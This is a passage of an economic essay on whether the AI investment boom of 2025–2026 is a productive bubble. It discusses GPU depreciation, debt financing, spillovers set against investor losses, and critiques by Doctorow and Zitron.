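Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, argued in late 2025 that AI chips would be obsolete in two or three years, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that the price of renting an H100, a Hopper chip released in 2022, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some contracts ran to 2028. SemiAnalysis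 has an interest in the market because it helps labs find chips to rent, but it checked its survey of more than 100 participants against actual transactions.

Older chips were also earning money. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that the A100, released in 2020, was still profitable for inference. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud service retired earlier Nvidia chips seven to nine years after their launch. New generations arrived more slowly then, but Azure's record and the rental prices of 2026 together suggest that two or three years is too short an estimate of a chip's life.

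Burry answered evidence of this kind by comparing old chips to the old planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush, which earn little and are not worth much. The comparison fits a chip that barely covers its running costs, but not one whose rent has risen by almost 40 per cent. His better point, which DSHR's Blog develops, is that old chips are valuable because customers cannot get enough new ones, so they would lose much of that value if the shortage ended.

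The evidence from early 2026 therefore does little to test Hobart's reply, because he was describing a glut and the rents came from a shortage. The first signs of a looser market appeared in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by more than a quarter and that Anthropic was returning chips. Parekh also thought US limits on Chinese companies' access to chips might be freeing capacity for others, in which case the surplus would not show that customers had lost interest.

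EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), however, reported that chip rents rose that month. Both reports may be accurate, because average rents can rise while some sellers of the newest machines cut theirs. A few weeks of mixed prices do not show how much a five-year-old chip would earn in a long slump.

### Doctorow's question

In *What kind of bubble is AI?* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow asked what people could salvage from an AI bust. He compared two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals. WorldCom left fibre-optic cable that others bought cheaply and still use, while Enron left nothing. The dot-com crash left cheap servers and offices, and a generation of young people who had abandoned other subjects to learn web programming. He thought cryptocurrency had left little besides a few programmers and some bad digital art.

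Doctorow feared that large AI models would disappear because they cost so much to run. He sorted their uses by how much customers would pay and how much error they would tolerate. Teenagers who want pictures of their Dungeons & Dragons characters will accept a sixth finger but will not pay much, while hospitals would pay a great deal for software that replaced radiologists but could not accept its mistakes. If the only uses that tolerate errors bring in little money, revenue will not cover the running costs once investors stop subsidising them. Owners will then shut the servers down, and businesses that depend on AI will lose it without warning.

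Programming is the main exception to this scheme. Companies pay well for it, and software can test much of the code before anyone relies on it, so a model can make mistakes along the way. The shutdown Doctorow feared also requires revenue to fall below the cost of running the chips, and covering that cost takes much less revenue than repaying the cost of buying them. The same reasoning applies to the owner of a finished data centre as to the owner of the half-built one, so the owner should keep operating as long as the additional revenue exceeds the additional cost.

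Doctorow expected small models, which he called "toy" models in 2023, to survive a bust because anyone can run them on ordinary computers and someone else has already paid to train them. By late 2025, Nvidia was selling a $4,000 desktop computer that could reportedly run models with up to 200 billion parameters, and SemiAnalysis lists open models such as GLM and Kimi among the causes of the 2026 chip shortage. A business that lost its AI supplier could switch to an open model. But Doctorow's warning that a crash would interrupt the supply of new models still applies, because open models are also expensive to train.

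He was less sure about skills. Many people had learned to use PyTorch and TensorFlow, software for building models, but those tools were tied to Meta and Google, and knowing them would be worth less if the companies' AI projects closed. The skills Hobart has in mind depend less on any one supplier. Someone who has learned to describe a task clearly, check the result and notice typical errors can do so with any available model.

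### A bust that starts with money

Hobart warned that a slowdown a year or two after his essay would take a different form. Models have improved sharply since then, and soaring demand for coding agents such as Claude Code helped cause the chip shortage of early 2026. Yet according to EconoTimes, the average price customers paid for tokens from large models fell by 39 per cent between October and November 2026, while the number of tokens they used rose by 79 per cent. Their spending rose by only 8 per cent, after growing by 40 per cent the month before.

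After a price cut of that size, use has to rise by about 64 per cent to keep revenue level. Use rose slightly more than that in November. If prices keep falling and use grows more slowly, labs could lose revenue even as their models improve and more people use them. A bust could also begin if lenders decide that the borrowers' forecasts are too optimistic.

A bust that began in either way would change who benefits. Companies that build products on top of the labs' models would still get cheaper tokens, but the next model might replace those products, at least until the labs could no longer afford to train it. Some half-built projects would stand empty because even an owner who would gain by finishing has to find someone to lend the money needed to finish.

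Lenders could also find that their collateral was worth much less than they had assumed. DSHR's Blog gives the example of a borrower who defaults a year after taking delivery of its chips. A lender that assumed a five-year life would value them at 80 per cent of the purchase price, but with a new generation about to ship, a buyer might offer only 20 per cent. That buyer could charge much lower rents than the original owner and still make a profit, so bankruptcy sales could cause the token glut even if models kept improving.

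## When over-investment is worth its losses

Bankruptcy sales of chips can make AI cheaper for users, but the chips' former owners and their lenders lose money. An investment's private return is what its investors earn, while its social return also includes everyone else's gains and losses. Hobart's case requires AI spending to have a positive social return even if its private return is negative.

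### Adding up the gains and losses

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose investors spend 100 on data centres and models and recover 60. Other people gain 70 from cheaper AI and from methods they can copy. Society's gain is

60 + 70 − 100 = 30

although investors have lost 40. If the bust also sets off a crash that costs the wider economy 40 in lost output, society loses 10.

The 100 has to be spending on real things, such as chips, labour and concrete. Losses on share prices are often transfers. If somebody pays 200 for shares worth 100, the buyer loses 100 and the seller gains it. *It's Hard to Spend Overvalued Stock*, an August 2026 post in Capital Gains, Hobart's newsletter explaining finance, gives the example of AOL's merger with Time Warner at the height of the dot-com boom. AOL's side took 55 per cent of the combined company, although Time Warner brought most of the earnings.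 The merger turned out badly, but AOL had exchanged some of its overvalued stock for a share of a real business.

So far the example compares the bubble with building nothing. Without a bubble, companies would probably still have built something, but more slowly. Suppose the slow builders just cover their costs and other people gain 20 from what they build. The bubble then leaves society only 10 better off than slow building would have. If other people gain 50 instead, the bubble leaves society 20 worse off than slow building would have, even without a crash.

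Often a bubble mainly changes when a technology arrives. If a technology is worth 10 a year to people other than its investors, and a bubble brings it forward by three years, the bubble's benefit to those people is 30, not the total from every later year. The growth in internet users that Hobart and Huber set against the dot-com losses needs the same adjustment, because many of those people would have gone online anyway.

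A productive bubble therefore has to meet four conditions. It must produce large spillovers, and the assets or knowledge behind them must outlast the bust. It must bring progress that slower investment would not have brought nearly as soon. And its losses must not spread far through the financial system.

Morck (2021) argues in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* that innovation earns society a return several times higher than it earns the innovators, so investors who consider only their own returns fund too little of it. Stock market manias flood fashionable technologies with capital and may make up some of the shortfall. This supports Hobart's view even where suppliers don't need to coordinate. But the argument is about innovation, and much AI spending buys more of the same equipment. Another data centre full of familiar chips may lower prices for users but teach its builders little.

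The timing condition is easiest to meet when each part is worthless without the others, as in Hobart's example of cars and filling stations. It is harder to meet for data centres, because the big cloud companies were already building them before the boom and could have continued at a slower pace.

### Why it matters who supplied the money

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and turns out to be worth 60. If shareholders supplied all the money, they lose 40 and owe nobody anything. If they supplied 20 and borrowed 80, they lose 20 and the lender loses the other 20. A bank with only 8 of its own money behind that loan cannot absorb the loss. It has to raise more capital, cut its lending to sound businesses or fail. The data centre loses 40 in value either way, but borrowing can spread the loss to people who never invested in AI.

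Hobart (2026) titled an October post *Good Stocks and Bad Borrowers* and subtitled it "Equity and debt capture different parts of the distribution", without mentioning AI in either. The distribution is the range of possible outcomes for a company. Shareholders own whatever is left after the debts, so they gain most from a great success, while lenders never get more than their money back with interest. For example, a start-up might need 100 and have a one-in-five chance of being worth 1,000, but otherwise be worthless. Shareholders who put up the money would own something worth 200 on average. A lender charging 10 per cent would collect 110 one time in five, or 22 on average. The start-up is a good stock but a bad borrower, and a bubble that leads lenders to treat it as a good borrower exposes them to risk that shareholders should bear.

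Hobart thinks people are on average too tempted by debt. In *The Leverage Constraint*, an older Capital Gains post, he says owners can turn a good company into a bad one just by changing how they finance it. He also explains how losses spread between investment funds that borrow heavily, often holding assets worth six to ten times their own money. When one of a fund's strategies loses a lot, the fund reduces all its other bets too. Its sales push down prices, which hurts other funds with the same holdings, and they sell as well.

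In Capital Gains' *From Tech Bubble to Financial Engineering* (August 2026), Hobart describes the 1920s as a technology boom with sound foundations that borrowing made fragile. Electricity was making factories more productive, and tractors were freeing farm workers to staff them. But companies also began lending spare cash to stock market speculators at 6 to 9 per cent interest. Hobart imagines a company that earns $1 a share and trades at $25 a share. If it lends the dollar at 8 per cent instead of paying it out, it earns $1.08 the next year, and at the same price-to-earnings ratio its shares trade at $27. The buyer may be borrowing at 8 per cent to own shares that earn 4 per cent, and part of those earnings comes from lending to buyers like them.

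A fall in the market would therefore have cut company profits directly. Easy interest income also gave companies a reason to neglect their factories, which would have weakened the real growth behind the boom. Hobart does not extend this warning to AI. The post mentions AI only in a link at the end, as a field where financial engineering is usefully separating different kinds of risk.

That separation is useful if the people who take each risk understand it and can afford the loss. Bond investors are taking on more of AI's risk, and some may not have chosen to. The credit strategist Tarek Hamid, quoted by Carrier Management (2026), said that bond portfolios used to depend on interest rates and how banks performed, but would now depend on how technology companies performed. Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, wrote that it was still unclear as of July whether customers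 would use the new capacity, whether it would generate cash, whether investors could absorb the debt, and whether the sites would get power.

Lenders have some protection because they are repaid before shareholders. Semafor's *Why the private-credit panic is misplaced* points out that loans with first claim on the borrower's assets make up three-quarters of the $16 billion flagship loan fund run by Blue Owl, a large private lender. But Semafor was discussing loans to software companies, which may lose customers if AI succeeds. Data centre loans are more likely to go bad if AI disappoints, and a first claim on old chips is worth little if their resale price has collapsed.

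Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* notes that many private lenders publish their holdings, which included more than $500 billion of loans to software companies by the end of 2025, but that much of the financing for AI infrastructure is far harder to observe. Nobody can therefore estimate with confidence how far the losses would spread.

### What a bust would do to growth

Even a boom without debt supports growth while it lasts. Hobart accepted in The Diff that a slowdown in AI capex would slow the whole American economy. He estimated that AI accounts for about 6 per cent of nominal GDP growth, which comes to 0.3 percentage points if nominal GDP is growing by 5 per cent a year.

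He attached two caveats to the estimate. It compares companies' 2024 spending with their 2025 plans and assumes that most of them spend mainly at home. A growing industry's share of growth also tends to look large, because shrinking industries reduce the total. If one industry adds 3, another adds 2 and a third subtracts 4, the economy grows by 1, and the first industry appears to account for 300 per cent of that growth.

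GDP growth would slow even if companies held their capex steady. Raising annual capex from 300 to 400 adds 100 to that year's growth. Holding it at 400 the next year adds nothing, and cutting it back to 300 subtracts 100.

A fall in share prices would do further damage. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, published in February 2026, notes that seven big technology companies had gained $16 trillion in value in three years, and that the wealthier Americans who own most shares also do much of the country's spending. If shareholders cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lost, a $5 trillion loss would reduce spending by $150 billion, about half a per cent of American GDP. The 3 cents is an illustrative assumption, but the calculation shows that a crash could do the economy considerable harm even if nobody defaulted.

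Hobart is cautious about blaming slumps on crashes. In his August 2026 post on the 1920s, he notes that the American recession began in August 1929, before the market fell, and that the Depression had many causes. But he says the stock market mattered less to the economy then than later, so a crash of the same size might do more harm now.

### If investors abandon AI

Hobart told TBPN that technology executives' inexperience with debt worried him less than what investors would do after a bust. As TBPN Digest summarises his argument, investors were very reluctant to back internet companies for years after the dot-com crash, and Mark Zuckerberg's social network looked dated when he started it in 2004. He could go ahead anyway because a student could build Facebook in a dormitory. Nobody can build a frontier AI model that way, so Hobart thinks progress would stop if large investors decided the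 field was not worth funding.

This concession damages Hobart's case more than he suggests, because it affects the main benefit he expects from a bubble. If a boom brings one advance forward by three years and the loss of funding then delays the next by five, the second arrives two years later than it would have without the boom. AI depends more on continued funding than most of the technologies in his historical cases.

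A complete halt seems unlikely while the largest cloud companies can pay for research out of their profits. Independent labs are more exposed. In August 2026 Hobart noted in Capital Gains that the large sums AI labs raised did not put investors off, because models are expensive to train and serve, and rising demand meant OpenAI and Anthropic could use the money well. If demand disappointed, investors could see the same large requests for money as a reason to leave.

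### Are bubbles always destructive?

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, rejects the idea of a productive bubble. In *Premium* on 20 November, Zitron (2026) called bubbles "always, without fail, destructive" and said they really benefit only the wealthiest people. He complained that people who defend a bubble by saying there will be winners never explain who will win or how.

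Hobart and Zitron agree that bubbles destroy capital, but disagree about whether anyone else gains enough to make up for it. The dot-com boom makes Zitron's universal claim hard to maintain, because it left cheap fibre-optic cable that people who had never owned a technology share later used. Zitron's complaint about unnamed winners applies to some defenders of the AI boom, but Hobart names several winners, including users and the companies that build products on cheap models.

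Zitron's argument is stronger on who bears the losses. In the worked example, society's gain of 30 means the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing makes them do so. Someone who loses a job in the crash isn't helped by other people's access to cheap tokens. Hobart answers in his August 2025 essay that an economy where AI keeps raising productivity would be harsher but would have a large enough tax base to soften some of the effects. That depends on governments collecting the money and spending it on the people who lost out.

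Zitron also partly blames the hype for models that help ordinary criminals break into computers, because it helped AI companies raise the money to build those models. The calculation should include such harms. If the boom causes other people losses of 20 through crime, their gain falls from 70 to 50 and society's gain falls from 30 to 10.

Hobart leaves misuse out of the costs in his August 2025 essay. He treats faster progress as a remedy for one harm, flattery, because a lab with better models to sell would want its users to succeed and be able to afford those models. On TBPN he described a harm from wider use of AI. People once had to read and reason before they could write a coherent argument, but now a nine-year-old can have a chatbot write her side of a quarrel with a sibling. He expects a growing divide between people who think because they enjoy it and people for whom thinking becomes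 optional. He did not say how much this should count against the boom.

### Could a smaller boom have done better?

An essay in American Affairs accepts that language models have some value, but doubts that it is enough to justify an industry that needs trillions of dollars for very large general-purpose models. By its calculation, OpenAI spent $2.25 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. The essay predicts that users, who paid $4 billion that year, will not soon pay hundreds of billions, because models that only match patterns cannot reliably do valuable work.

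Much of that prediction is now out of date. The essay cites a study in which AI made programmers slower, but demand for coding agents has since helped revenue grow rapidly at labs such as Anthropic. Low revenue also wouldn't necessarily mean that AI had little social value, because competition between labs can hold prices far below what AI is worth to its users. In that case, investors lose money on a product that does a great deal of good.

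Even if the models are valuable, the boom may be too large. Suppose that, of the 100 invested in the worked example, the first 60 returns 50 to investors and 60 to everyone else, a gain of 50 for society. The last 40 returns only 10 to investors and 10 to everyone else, a loss of 20. The whole boom still gains society 30, but society would have gained 50 if investors had stopped at 60.

Hobart partly accepts this, since he thought people might one day regret the last $200 billion of capital spending. His coordination argument is a partial defence, because the optimism that persuades suppliers to build the first 60 may not exist without the other 40. That is a reason to tolerate some waste, but it sets no limit on how much.

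### What else the money could have done

The price of chips, power and staff roughly reflects what other buyers would have paid for them, but not the benefits those buyers would have created for other people. If the same 100 had gone into medical research that just repaid its investors and gave others 40, the AI boom's gain of 30 would be a loss of 10 by comparison. The force of Morck's argument therefore depends on where the money comes from. If investors underfund innovation generally, a boom does much more good by drawing money out of property speculation than out of other research.

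Hobart and Huber believe that rich countries have become too cautious, which implies that much of the capital going into AI would otherwise have gone somewhere safe and unproductive. The evidence on what AI borrowing displaces is thin. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Patterson and Mallaby connect the scale of AI financing with US government bond yields close to levels last seen before the 2008 crisis. Higher yields make mortgages and business loans more expensive, but government deficits and inflation also raise yields. Chicago Booth reports a fear that AI debt will crowd out other borrowers, but doesn't measure how much it has done so.

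Hobart argues that the power will have other buyers after a bust. That does not help households now, and American Affairs says data centres have already shifted much of their large utility costs onto local customers. Cheap electricity later might compensate those customers if they live near the surplus.

Hobart has no real answer to the concern that the boom takes talent from other work. In the August 2025 issue of The Diff, he treated the arrival of very young founders in AI as a useful sign of how many opportunities the technology had opened, but he did not ask what they would have worked on otherwise. Training more engineers takes years, so in the short run an AI company that hires an experienced power engineer or chip designer usually takes that person from another project.
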